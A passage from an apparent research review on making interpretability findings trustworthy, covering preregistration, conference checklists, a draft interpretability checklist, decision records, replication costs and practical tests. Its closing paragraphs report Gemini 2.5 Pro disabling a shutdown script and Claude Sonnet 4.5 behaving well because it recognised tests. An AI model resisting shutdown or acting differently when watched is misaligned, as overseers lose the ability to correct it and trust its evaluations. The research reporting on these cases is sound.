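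Rubin argues that the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory work is unclear. A researcher may see a result and then find an old paper that predicted it. The hypothesis is older than the data, even though the researcher chose to test it after seeing the result. For probes and circuits, it is more useful to ask whether anyone on the team had seen results on the test data before settling the analysis. If so, the reported score may be too high, regardless of who proposed the hypothesis or when.

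Some interpretability claims are tests by this standard, or should be. Examples are the claims that one type of SAE yields more interpretable features than another and that a probe detects deception in new conversations. The case for a plan is strongest for the probe, because someone may rely on it to monitor a model.

### Cheap runs, gamed plans and shared code

Vaccaro also answers five other objections. These concern experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, so not all of the answers apply to interpretability.

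Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argue that preregistration suits expensive experiments. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make it easier to search for a flattering result, so a plan is more necessary. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies, are also cheap to repeat, yet many scientists endorse registering them because their authors have so many choices to make.

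The comparison fits interpretability well, since a public model, like a body of published studies, exists before anyone writes a plan. But a plan does not slow down a researcher who searches first and registers afterwards. Where runs take little compute, a multiverse analysis is more useful than committing to one specification. Preregistration is more useful when good test data are scarce. For example, a team with only a few hundred labelled examples of real deception can't easily replace them after using them to choose a probe.

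Researchers can also game preregistration by exploring widely and registering only what worked. Vaccaro would have them disclose their pilot work, but in interpretability this offers little protection unless someone else holds the test data. A record of pilot work is more useful to honest researchers, who could otherwise forget how many probes they trained before one succeeded.

Another objection is that preregistration favours significance tests. Vaccaro answers that researchers can equally well register a metric, an estimate or a threshold for a prediction. Interpretability researchers need this option because they rarely report p-values.

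Vaccaro concedes that any single registered specification is arbitrary, and suggests registering a set of specifications (a multiverse) with a rule for combining the results. This prevents researchers from choosing a convenient summary afterwards, but the registered summary can still be misleading, as Mahale's pooling of small and large circuits was.

The last objection is that machine-learning researchers already share their code, so anyone can check their work. Vaccaro replies that shared code lets others reproduce the final analysis but does not reveal the versions the authors abandoned. Reviewers also rarely have the time or money to try alternatives.

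Shared materials can achieve more in interpretability than this reply suggests. Chen discovered the mark-counting shortcut by examining tests on a public website, and Miller and colleagues varied the ablation choices for three published circuits. Preregistration would probably not have exposed either problem, because the original researchers could have committed in advance to the same flawed test or arbitrary choice. But these checks came after publication, and researchers devoted whole papers to them. Few findings will receive that much attention, so readers will depend on what the authors disclose for most of them.

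## Reporting checklists and what one for interpretability would ask

Reporting checklists apply to every author who submits a paper, including those who did not plan their study in advance. Machine-learning conferences have required them for several years, so there is some evidence of what they achieve. The main checklists contain no questions specific to interpretability.

### How a conference checklist works

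At NeurIPS, authors complete the checklist themselves and submit it in the same file as the paper, but it does not count towards the page limit. They answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. For a "yes", the justification should point to the relevant section. If the checklist is missing, the organisers reject the paper without sending it to reviewers. Reviewers can see the answers, and the final version of the checklist appears with the published paper.

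The first question in NeurIPS's *paper information checklist* is whether the main claims "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Later questions cover limitations, proofs, experimental settings, error bars, computing resources, ethics and licences. One is whether the paper provides "open access to the data and code", with instructions good enough to reproduce the main results. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) answers this question by listing the test tasks, settings, scripts and result tables in its public package. It also states that the package omits the models' raw responses, so anyone who wants to reread them needs access to a private archive or has to rerun the tests.

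Answering "no" has few direct consequences. The NeurIPS instructions, as printed in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), describe it as "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, for example that error bars would take too much computation. The checklist makes omissions easier to see, but reviewers still decide whether they matter and treat the answers as one factor among several. They can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. NeurIPS also tells reviewers of datasets and evaluations, in its 2026 guidelines, that authors who are open about limitations should be "rewarded rather than punished".

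The checklist grew out of a programme at NeurIPS 2019, which Pineau and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. The programme combined a policy encouraging authors to submit code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a first checklist. Two years later the conference introduced a broader checklist, which took some of its exact wording from the first and other ideas from documentation standards for datasets and models (NeurIPS, 2021).

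Language-processing conferences adopted their own checklist in 2020. Under NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, authors report the average running time, the number of parameters and the validation performance corresponding to each test result. If they searched over training settings, they also report how many trials they ran and how they chose among them. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for these conferences, now uses a "responsible research" checklist based mostly on the NeurIPS one. One of its questions is whether readers can tell if a reported result is a maximum, an average or a single run. The answer would reveal when a paper reports only its best probe, if the authors count each layer and token position as a run.

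REFORMS (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is a 32-question checklist for scientists in other fields who use machine learning, for example to predict disease. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the questions. Some questions concern leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the model during training. These would suit probes, because a probe can appear to generalise when the same prompt templates occur in its training and test data. REFORMS has no questions about interventions inside a model.

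### Whether checklists change what authors do

Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers linking to code rose from under half in 2018 to nearly three quarters in 2019. The checklist and the code policy operated together, and sharing code was already becoming more common, so we can't attribute the rise to either one. About a third of reviewers said the checklist had helped them evaluate a paper. Authors answered "not applicable" to the question about error bars for 36% of submissions, which suggests that many did not think their results had any uncertainty worth reporting.

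Code sharing also rose at CVPR, a computer-vision conference outside the NeurIPS programme. Counts in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) imply that the share of accepted papers with a code link rose from 58% in 2021 to 68% in 2022, then stayed between 66% and 68% until 2025. A language model detected the links, and the paper describes actual code availability as slightly worse.

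Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to the language-processing checklist. Papers more often reported training settings, validation performance, computing costs and summary statistics after the checklist was introduced. This is some of the best evidence that a checklist changes what machine-learning authors write, although it compares papers from different years, and other habits may have changed too. Only 46% of submissions promised to release their code. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful researchers write better papers and can answer "yes" more often, but the pattern still gives authors a reason to choose "yes" when in doubt.

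Reviewers rarely check whether a "yes" on a checklist is true. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used AI agents to compare 100 randomly chosen empirical papers with their code. It won the Best Paper Award at the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026). Of the 100 papers, 87 released code, but for only 8 did the agents find the code behind every result they traced. The agents reported 609 discrepancies, a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did.

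Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 2 wrong and 10 trivial. The agents therefore raised few false alarms, but this check can't measure how many problems they missed. Udell (2026), in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, reports that the best system found 46.7% of a different set of 92 known mismatches between papers and code. The count of 8 papers in 100 is less certain, because an agent can fail to find code that exists. It still suggests that a truthful "yes" to the question about open code is weak evidence that readers could reproduce a particular figure.

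NeurIPS has also tried using AI to check the answers before submission. In a 2024 trial, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an assistant that compared their checklist with their manuscript. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and over 70% of those who responded to a survey found the assistant useful. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. Authors could also get a better assessment by rewriting their justifications without changing the manuscript. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that the assistant read only the text, so it could not compare a claim with the code.

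Dong and colleagues designed a checklist whose answers an agent could test by running the code, and used it on 36 papers accepted at the conference STAI-X 2026. For every figure and table of results, authors gave the command that produces it, the expected output and how much a new run might differ. They also stated whether others could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and why. The agent then tried to reproduce each result, and a person approved any request for changes before the authors received it.

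The agent's first attempt succeeded for 48 of 133 results. For 68 of the other 85, it did not recommend asking the authors for anything, since a check can fail because the data are private or the experiment takes too long to rerun. It did recommend requests about 3 of the 48 successes. The conference raised 20 issues, which authors had to resolve before their papers could enter the proceedings. Reviewers eventually closed all 20, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

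When Dong and colleagues repeated the audits of ten papers with blank checklists, the agent inspected different code and made different requests. A checklist can therefore make an audit more accurate by explaining why a result will not run, but a misleading answer could also steer an auditor away from a real problem.

### Lessons from medicine

Medical researchers have used CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, since 1996. Turner and colleagues (2012) reviewed evaluations that covered more than 16,000 trial reports. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 measures of complete reporting, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, so those that do may already have had stricter editors.

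A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Hair and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned about 1,700 manuscripts on animal research at *PLOS ONE* either to the journal's usual process or to a requirement that authors submit a completed ARRIVE checklist. The requirement made little difference, and no paper in either group complied fully. In a small randomised trial at *BMJ Open*, Blanco and colleagues (2020) had someone compare some of the manuscripts with the CONSORT checklist and tell the authors what was missing. Those manuscripts reported about 1.4 more of ten core items than the others. The two trials used different checklists, but they suggest that a checklist works better when somebody checks the manuscript against it.

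Even then, some omissions are hard to see. CONSORT requires authors to disclose any change to a trial's outcome measures after the trial began, which is like switching metrics in interpretability. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, with the trials' registered plans. In 58 of them, they found outcomes dropped or added without disclosure, or similar problems that called for a correction. They could find these changes only because the plans were on record. Interpretability papers seldom have a registered plan, so readers usually have no way to check an answer such as "we tried one layer".

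### A circuit paper that answers "yes" to everything

A circuit study can satisfy every NeurIPS checklist question about experiments without reporting the choices that most affected its result. Suppose a team runs a circuit-discovery method with seven scoring rules, four kinds of corrupted prompt and three cut-offs. Most of the 84 combinations produce a circuit that performs poorly or is too big to describe. The team writes up one circuit with 20 edges, which matches the full model's answer on 90% of 1,000 prompts.

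The first NeurIPS question is about claims. The team claims to have found a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on this task, and its experiment supports that, so the answer is "yes".

In the checklist item on experimental settings, authors state whether they have given the details needed to understand the results, including how they chose the training settings. The team lists its scoring rule, prompts and cut-off. A conscientious author might add that there were 83 other combinations of these, but the item's examples are about training a model, such as data splits and optimisers, and this team didn't train one.

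The paper also reports a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 92% around its 90% agreement rate, since the standard error with 1,000 prompts is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. That interval describes how one fixed circuit would score on other prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether other prompts would have led to the same circuit. NeurIPS asks authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture, and "the sample of test prompts" is a complete answer.

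For open code, the team releases a script that rebuilds the 20-edge circuit exactly but includes none of the other combinations.

The question about computing resources comes closest to covering the missing information, because authors should disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the reported experiments. But readers could not learn what failed from an answer such as "about 80 times more". The answer is even less informative for probes, because training 160 of them on a model's stored activations may take less computing than collecting the activations did, so an extensive search can look like a small one.

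An SAE paper would have similar gaps. Its authors would describe the SAE's size, training data and perhaps its random seed, but no question would prompt them to say how they chose the features in their figures, whether those features appear with another seed, or how the same method scores on a network with random weights.

### A draft checklist for interpretability

The new draft checklist below is based on the failures described in earlier sections and on recommendations by Lan and colleagues and Méloux and colleagues. No conference has adopted or tested it. Authors would skip questions that do not apply to their method and could answer "not done" to any other question.

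| Topic | Question for authors | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | How many models, layers, token positions, features and settings did you try, and how many do you report? | The best of 160 useless probes scores about 59% on 200 test items. |
| Selection | How did you choose the features or examples shown, and what does a random sample look like? | One SAE feature worked as a clean switch, but a screen of 50 found no other like it. |
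| Test data | Which choices did you make after seeing results on the test data? | Choosing the best instructions for each test set afterwards raised a deception probe's average AUC from 0.721 to 0.797. |
| Rival labels | What else could your probe or feature be detecting, and which test rules it out? | Earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play. |
| Random network | How does the method score on the same network with random weights? | Sentiment probes on BERT did no better than probes on random copies. |
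| Simple baseline | How well does the best simple rule do without the explanation or the activations? | Counting marks scored 97% on a test where language models with explanations scored 84%. |
| Seeds | How many of the reported features recur in an SAE trained with another seed? | In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match. |
| Resampling | What is the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 resamples of the prompts? Explain any value below 0.8. | The average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. |
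| Circuit size | How many edges does the circuit have, and does your description hold for smaller and larger ones? | Every circuit with 5,000 or more edges in GPT-2 small fitted the same description. |
| Ablation | What did you replace, and with what? How does the result change with at least one alternative? | One set of edges looked 85 percentage points more accurate when the test kept whole nodes active. |
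| Prompts | What is the result for each prompt template separately? | Circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no edges. |
| Metric | Which other metrics did you calculate, and what did they show? | Two SAE designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on one metric and 0.01 on another. |
| Causal claims | If you claim that the model uses something, which intervention shows it, and at what strengths? | Removing features chosen only for their match to a probe changed about 6% of answers, compared with 13% for features that also affected the output. |
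| Failed runs | How many runs crashed, gave no result or missed your threshold? On which concepts did the method fail? | In one grid of circuit analyses, 8,279 of 15,840 produced no acceptable circuit. |
| Precision | What numerical format did you use, and does a more precise one change the result? | Interference between merged models was mostly rounding error in a 16-bit format. |

Most of these questions need a number or a description as an answer because a "yes" would reveal little. A researcher who checked three layers to confirm a result and one who searched 32 to find it would both answer "yes" to "Did you examine several layers?" Numbers also let readers correct for the search themselves.

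Of the checklist's questions, authors have most reason to dislike the one about failed runs. In 2026 NeurIPS listed "Negative Results" among its types of contribution, so a team can now submit a method's failure as a separate paper. That does not help readers of a successful paper whose failures nobody wrote up. Authors can report the number of failed runs in one line, and an honest count should not be grounds for rejection, just as answering "no" to a checklist question is not grounds for rejection now.

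The figure of 0.8 for resampling is the tentative minimum from Méloux and colleagues' variance study, and they want wider discussion before anyone treats it as a standard. If two circuits have the same number of edges and share a fraction s of them, their overlap is

J = s / (2 − s)

An overlap of 0.8 therefore means they share 89% of their edges. Only one combination of model and task in the study reached that level.

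Requiring an overlap of 0.8 would cause problems. Very small circuits can reach it because they contain only the strongest edge or two, so authors could pass by raising the cut-off for including edges. Very large circuits overlap partly by chance. Two random circuits that each contain half of a network's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.33, because each shares half its edges with the other. A low overlap can also be harmless when a model has several interchangeable routes, as the copying experiments with Pythia models suggested. Under the draft, authors would therefore report the overlap and the circuit's size, and explain a low overlap. They could do this well with a test showing that the different circuits do the same job.

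Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the strength of an intervention rather than reporting one setting. When they corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise, the circuits changed with the amount of noise and were least consistent at an amplitude of about 0.2. Researchers who tried only one amplitude would not know whether the components they found matter in general or only at that amplitude. The questions about ablation and causal claims are meant to reveal this kind of dependence.

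### Guidelines that change with the evidence

Any fixed checklist will go out of date. A better scoring method might make resampling less important, and someone may discover another shortcut like mark-counting. In a 2026 paper for the language-processing conference ACL, Lan and colleagues therefore propose that researchers write guidelines together and keep revising them.

Their plan centres on a public website for what they call continuous reviewing, which would supplement peer review. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper. Much of this work already exists but is scattered across forums and chat servers. For example, one researcher applied a different test to the published circuit for indirect object identification, recovered only fractions of the original effect, and reported this in a comment on a blog post.

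A guideline would begin as a proposal, such as "run test X on every circuit", with links to the experiments behind it. Other researchers could add evidence for or against it, and professional auditors could adopt the guidelines that held up and follow later changes. Lan and colleagues also want software that records which earlier results a claim depends on and sends a warning when one of them fails. They say the guidelines should set only minimum requirements, each with a justification, and expect the community to remove arbitrary ones.

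Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor", and illustrate this with a hypothetical audit. A hospital wants to use a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers claim to have used activation patching to locate the components responsible. The auditors confirm that the corrupted prompts are realistic, check the baselines and reproduce the main plots on new data. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they compare "urgent" directly with "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect.

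For example, suppose the model gives the scores (logits) 1 to "urgent", 1 to "non-urgent" and 3 to some irrelevant word. The probability of "urgent" is then e/(e + e + e³), or about 11%. If patching a component lowers the irrelevant word's score from 3 to 1, all three words have a probability of 33%. The probability of "urgent" has tripled, but its score is still equal to that of "non-urgent".

This study would have passed a checklist that had no question about metrics. The draft checklist above includes one, but it will have other gaps that nobody has noticed yet. The auditors' preferred metric doesn't settle every case either. A researcher who wanted to know why the model stopped producing the irrelevant word would learn nothing from the difference between the other two scores. Reporting both metrics and saying which question each one answers is safer than always requiring the same one.

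Critics could object that interpretability is too young or changes too fast for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that techniques such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, and that starting early leaves time to find out where researchers disagree. They do not expect anyone to rely on the system until people have tested it in practice.

A harder problem is finding enough volunteers for the website, since researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles showing each person's reviews and partial contributions, but they have not tried this yet. Agreement among users could also entrench a common mistake. Fuzzing scores were already widely used when Chen found that a rule could beat language models by counting marks, and an earlier vote might well have recommended the scores. The proposal would help most if the website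 gave such counterexamples more weight than popularity.

### A running record of decisions

Authors fill in a checklist when they submit, often months after making the choices it covers. They could answer more accurately if they had recorded those choices as they made them.

Journals already ask authors to disclose that they used AI, but not which decisions it influenced. Because AI systems increasingly help researchers decide what to study, Trattner (2026) proposes in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that researchers keep a short record of these decisions as they work, so that other people can check them.

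NeurIPS required authors to declare their use of AI in its 2026 position paper track. So many submissions appeared to break the rules that the organisers judged declarations insufficient. They began asking for evidence of how a paper was produced when it showed signs of substantial AI involvement.

For an interpretability study, each entry could give the date, the decision, the alternatives, the reason and any results the team had already seen. An entry for an imaginary deception probe might read: "9 March. Switched from the last token to the average over the answer. Last token scored 0.58 on the development set, average scored 0.71. Test set not opened." In another, the team might note that it abandoned a set of role-play prompts because the probe failed on them. The team could then answer the draft's questions about search, test data and failed runs by going through the entries and counting.

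Unlike a preregistration, the record does not commit the team to anything, so it suits exploratory work. A researcher can freely investigate a surprising feature, provided they record each step. Readers can then see, for example, that the final analysis was the fifth attempt, and judge it accordingly.

AI agents that run experiments can keep such records automatically and include runs that a person would forget. The logs may be too long to read, in which case the decisions have to be extracted from them, as ForkSCOPE does for data analyses. Researchers can also delete an embarrassing session and start a new one. As with a preregistration, a copy held by a third party can show when the record was made but can't reveal runs that were left out of it.

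## What the tools cost, compared with replication and practical tests

Keeping a record of decisions takes a few minutes a day, but answering some questions in the draft checklist requires new experiments, such as training a second SAE. With the same time and computing, another team could instead replicate the study, or the researchers could run a practical test, which checks whether an explanation helps with a task such as detecting lies.

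### Computing

The compute needed to vary a choice depends mostly on how early the choice comes in the analysis. In Mahale's grid for GPT-2 small, one discovery run scores every edge for a given objective, replacement method, prompt type, template and sample of prompts. The metric and the threshold for accepting a circuit come in only afterwards, so each run covered 4 × 3 = 12 specifications, and 1,320 runs covered all 15,840. The statistical analysis did not need a GPU.

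Some choices affect the results too little to justify testing many options. Fixing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference to the flip rate, so Mahale could have used one sample instead of five and cut the number of runs from 1,320 to 264. Mahale's planned study of Pythia-160m uses three samples, which reduces the number of runs from 1,540 to 924.

Méloux and colleagues calculate that computing exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes 65 million runs, because each edge needs two runs per prompt. For a given prompt, the clean run is the same for every edge, so reusing it would roughly halve the total.

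Méloux and colleagues reran the whole pipeline each time they resampled the prompts. A prompt's scores usually don't depend on the other prompts in the sample, so a researcher who has stored the scores only needs to average them again for each resample. For GPT-2 small, 1,000 prompts produce 32.5 million scores, which take up about 130 megabytes, and a laptop can average them 100 times in seconds. This shortcut fails if the replacement activations are averages over the dataset, because those averages change with every resample.

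The estimates below assume a GPU that performs 100 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. Small models use GPUs inefficiently, so real costs could be several times higher.

| Check | What has to run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resample stored edge scores 100 times | Averages only | Seconds on a laptop |
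| Shuffle the labels 200 times for 160 probes | 32,000 probe fits at 0.1 seconds each | 1 hour on one processor core |
| Compare a probe on Gemma 2 9B with 20 random networks | 1,800 answers of 200 tokens, 20 times | 20 minutes, $1 |
| Compute exact edge scores for GPT-2 small | 65 million runs on 20-token prompts | 1 hour, $3 |
| Retrain an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B | 1 billion tokens through the model and the SAE | Up to 62 hours, $190 |
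| Retrain such an SAE for all 32 layers | The same tokens through the model once and 32 SAEs | 620 hours, $1,900 |
| Compare one such SAE with SAEs on 20 random networks | 20 models and 20 SAEs | Up to 1,250 hours, $3,700 |

Running Llama to produce the activations takes up to 44 of the 62 hours needed for a single SAE. Two SAEs trained side by side can share the activations, so a second seed adds only about 18 hours. Training both seeds together takes about 80 hours, compared with 124 if a team trains the second one later because a reviewer asked for it. Saving the activations for later is awkward because a billion tokens would take up about 8 terabytes per layer.

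For models of this size, even the most expensive check in the table probably costs less than a researcher's monthly salary. The cost rises with model size, and exact scoring becomes more expensive still because larger models usually have more edges.

### Researchers' time

Mahale fixed the decision thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the paper 12 August, so the main run, the analysis and the final writing took about six days. Mahale had already drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Most of the design and programming, which included finding a published source for every option, came on top of those six days. The software has 343 automated tests. Someone studying another task could reuse much of the code but would still have to decide which options are defensible for that task.

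A preregistration is usually less work than a multiverse analysis, but many researchers expect it to be a burden. *A survey of researchers' attitudes to preregistration in animal research* (Priboi, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 418 people who direct animal experiments in Switzerland. The barriers they named most often were bureaucracy (77.6%), time (71.4%) and low flexibility (65.7%). Only 10% had ever preregistered a study and 39.2% had never heard of the practice, so these figures mostly reflect expectations. Those who had tried it were less negative, perhaps because it is easier than it looks or because they already liked the idea.

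Researchers can also end up registering a plan after the study has started. Priboi and colleagues registered theirs on 25 June 2024, the day before their four-week survey closed, and they disclose this in the paper.

Few biologists have experience with preregistration. Pellegrini and Toelch (2026), in *The long horizon of animal study preregistration*, report only 550 preregistered preclinical studies worldwide by 2025, although clinical researchers have registered trials for over two decades. Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues (2026), in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, accept that preregistration can make research more credible, but ask why so few life scientists use it and whether the format could be adapted to suit them better.

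According to *The Case for Preregistration in Cell Biology*, preregistration takes little extra effort because most cell biologists already write a basic plan in a notebook before they enter the lab, and they can upload that plan to a public or private repository.

But a plan that takes little effort, such as a page of notes uploaded in minutes, may not bring much benefit. In *Why I like preregistration (and it's not about p-hacking)* (2025), a statistician who has worked on hundreds of projects, only a few of them preregistered, values preregistration because it involves simulating data and trying out the analysis in advance. Such a simulation can take days.

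Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much work a false finding would waste. Suppose a plan takes 10 hours, and a false finding would waste 500 hours of other people's work. The plan saves as much time as it takes if it lowers the probability of a false finding by 2 percentage points. If the finding is minor and would waste only 20 hours if false, the plan would have to lower the probability by 50 points. A short plan for the final test, written after exploration ends, therefore makes more sense than a plan for every experiment.

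### Delay, small teams and secrecy

Interpretability researchers often work on short schedules. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that their team at Google DeepMind aims to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working. A plan that takes a day to write would use one of those ten working days. A registered report would be impractical if outside reviewers needed several weeks. Thomas and colleagues suggest waiting for the next eligible model release, but the median wait in their study was 10 days, so this would take about as long as the project.

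Small teams have less computing power to spare. Méloux and colleagues, who work at a French university, used a national computing centre, but the amount of computation needed still limited their exact scores to GPT-2 small. A rule that every SAE paper must test a second seed would be easy for a large company to follow but could stop a student from publishing. If one organisation released SAEs trained with several seeds for popular models, everyone else could run the check with almost no extra computation.

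Companies may also want to keep their plans secret, for example because a plan describes an unreleased model. Animal researchers similarly worry that competitors will steal their ideas. A private registration or a published hash keeps the plan secret until the study comes out. It helps outsiders less if the study never comes out, because they can't tell a failed experiment from an abandoned one.

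Keeping the test prompts secret can make a test better. If a public plan includes them, a later model may be trained on them, which would spoil the test for that model. Researchers can instead publish the rules and only a hash of the prompts.

### What AI agents make cheaper

AI agents make it faster to check a result, but also faster to search for a flattering one. Finding a useless probe that gets at least 119 of 200 test items right takes about 250 independent attempts on average. If each attempt takes a person half an hour, the search takes 125 hours, and few people would do it on purpose. An agent that needs one minute per attempt would finish in about four hours. This might happen without anyone intending to mislead, because a researcher who asks an agent for "the best probe" is asking for this search.

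The same agent could test the winning probe on new data in a minute, but someone has to supply the data. In the invented plan for a deception probe, the final test uses 600 answers, each from a different scenario. If a person needs five minutes to write and check each scenario, the full set takes 50 hours. Agents could write the scenarios too, but if they use the same model as the agents that wrote the training data, both sets may contain the same accidental clues.

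As agents improve, the number of analyses behind a result becomes a poorer guide to how much effort went into testing it. Test data that the analysts have not seen become relatively more valuable, because they are still hard to obtain when agents can do almost all the other work easily.

Agents also make it harder to justify skipping robustness checks. A researcher could once fairly leave out a second ablation method because the code might have taken several days to write. If an agent can write it in an afternoon, readers can reasonably expect to see the result.

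### Replication

Researchers have to preregister a study before they know whether the result will matter, but they can wait to replicate a finding until it becomes important. Suppose a plan takes 10 hours, a replication takes 100, and a share p of findings turn out to matter enough to check. Replicating only those takes 100p hours per finding, averaged over all findings, which is less than the 10 hours needed to plan each study if p is below 10%. This comparison leaves out the time people lose building on a false finding before anyone checks it. Replication and planning also catch different mistakes.

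A successful replication is strong evidence for a finding only if it would probably have failed if the finding were false. Suppose half of all findings are true, and 90% of the true ones replicate. If only 5% of the false ones replicate, a success raises the probability that a finding is true from 50% to 95%. But if the replication copies a flawed test from the original study, perhaps 60% of the false ones would replicate, and a success would raise the probability only to 60%. The mark-counting shortcut in tests of SAE explanations was this kind of flaw, and repeating the tests would have given the same scores.

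Rerunning the original code is the kind of replication that takes the least work, but it can miss mistakes in the early steps. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. When the teams started from the authors' final dataset, 58.2% of articles were fully reproducible, but only 28.4% were when they started from the raw data, because they also had to reconstruct the exclusions and variables.

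An early step in replicating an interpretability result is to run a script that rebuilds the published circuit from a saved list of prompts. If the script succeeds, the last part of the analysis works, but someone who wrote new prompts from the paper's description might still find a different circuit. Starting from the description takes longer, but it tests more of the choices that could have produced the result.

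Interpretability researchers publish replications. The 2026 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a track of the NeurIPS conference, accepted 16 papers, at least four of which re-examine interpretability work. Two of these four examine the same paper, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. One is by Erlich, Ben Zion and Shashoua and won an Outstanding Paper Award, and the other is by Ahmadi, Bârsan and colleagues.

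The original paper is an interesting case because its method avoids many of the choices that make circuits unstable. An ordinary MLP block passes its inputs through a curved function, which makes its weights hard to interpret directly. A bilinear block instead multiplies two weighted sums of the input x:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here W and V are matrices of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the two resulting vectors entry by entry. For any direction u in the output, the result is a quadratic function of the input, which a researcher can break down into separate terms:

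u · g(x) = Σ λₖ (eₖ · x)²

Each vector eₖ is an input pattern, and λₖ measures how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output in direction u. Researchers calculate both from the weights alone, so they don't have to choose prompts, corrupted inputs or replacement activations. Other choices remain, such as how to train the network, which output directions to examine and how many patterns to display. Replicators can test the effects of these choices by training new networks and looking at patterns that the original paper did not show.

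Two independent replications of a paper cost twice as much as one, but they make a failure easier to interpret. With a single failed replication, readers can't easily tell whether the original or the new study went wrong. If one of two teams fails and the other succeeds, comparing their procedures may reveal a choice that matters or a mistake by one team.

Most findings will never get even one replication, partly because researchers have little reason to do the work. Moher and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,630 biomedical researchers for *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*. In the survey, 83% thought it would be harder to get funding for a replication than for a new study, and 67% felt that their institution valued new research more. Even so, 57% said they had tried to replicate someone else's study. Only 7% of the people invited gave usable answers, and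 those who care about replication may have been more likely to respond. Still, the results suggest that many replications happen as part of other work and may go unpublished, since many researchers attempt them but few expect funding for them.

In interpretability, such informal replications are probably common, because a researcher who wants to build on a circuit usually has to reproduce it first. Publishing a short note about the attempt takes far less work than running a separate replication. Lan and colleagues have proposed a website to collect this kind of evidence.

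### The case for practical tests

Some interpretability researchers would put their effort into practical tests instead. Nanda and colleagues describe how their team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to problems that matter for the safety of future AI. They measure progress with "proxy tasks", which have an objective score and stand in for goals that nobody can test directly yet, such as catching a future model that hides its intentions.

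They came to this view partly through their work on SAEs, which took up much of the team's time in 2024. The team judged SAEs by how accurately they reproduced activations using few features. These scores improved, but the team could not say what level of accuracy would be good enough, or for what purpose. It learned more by trying to use SAEs. It had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better than ordinary probes on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They were more useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

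This history is a serious challenge to multiverse analysis, preregistration and checklists, the three tools from psychology and medicine, because they can make a result more trustworthy but can't ensure that the question was worth asking. A team could have preregistered an improvement in reconstruction, confirmed it across every layer and seed, and disclosed all its failed runs. The result would have been reliable, but it still would not have shown whether SAEs help anyone detect a dangerous model.

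Practical tests can also make some record-keeping unnecessary. If a lie detector works on conversations that an independent team wrote and labelled, it matters much less whether the developers trained one probe or 2,000, because a probe that did well by luck has no advantage on new data.

Such tests can also take little work. The DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. Before trying to examine the model's activations, the team read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. An elaborate circuit analysis would have taken much more work and might have been less convincing.

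Interpretability can also affect real decisions. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

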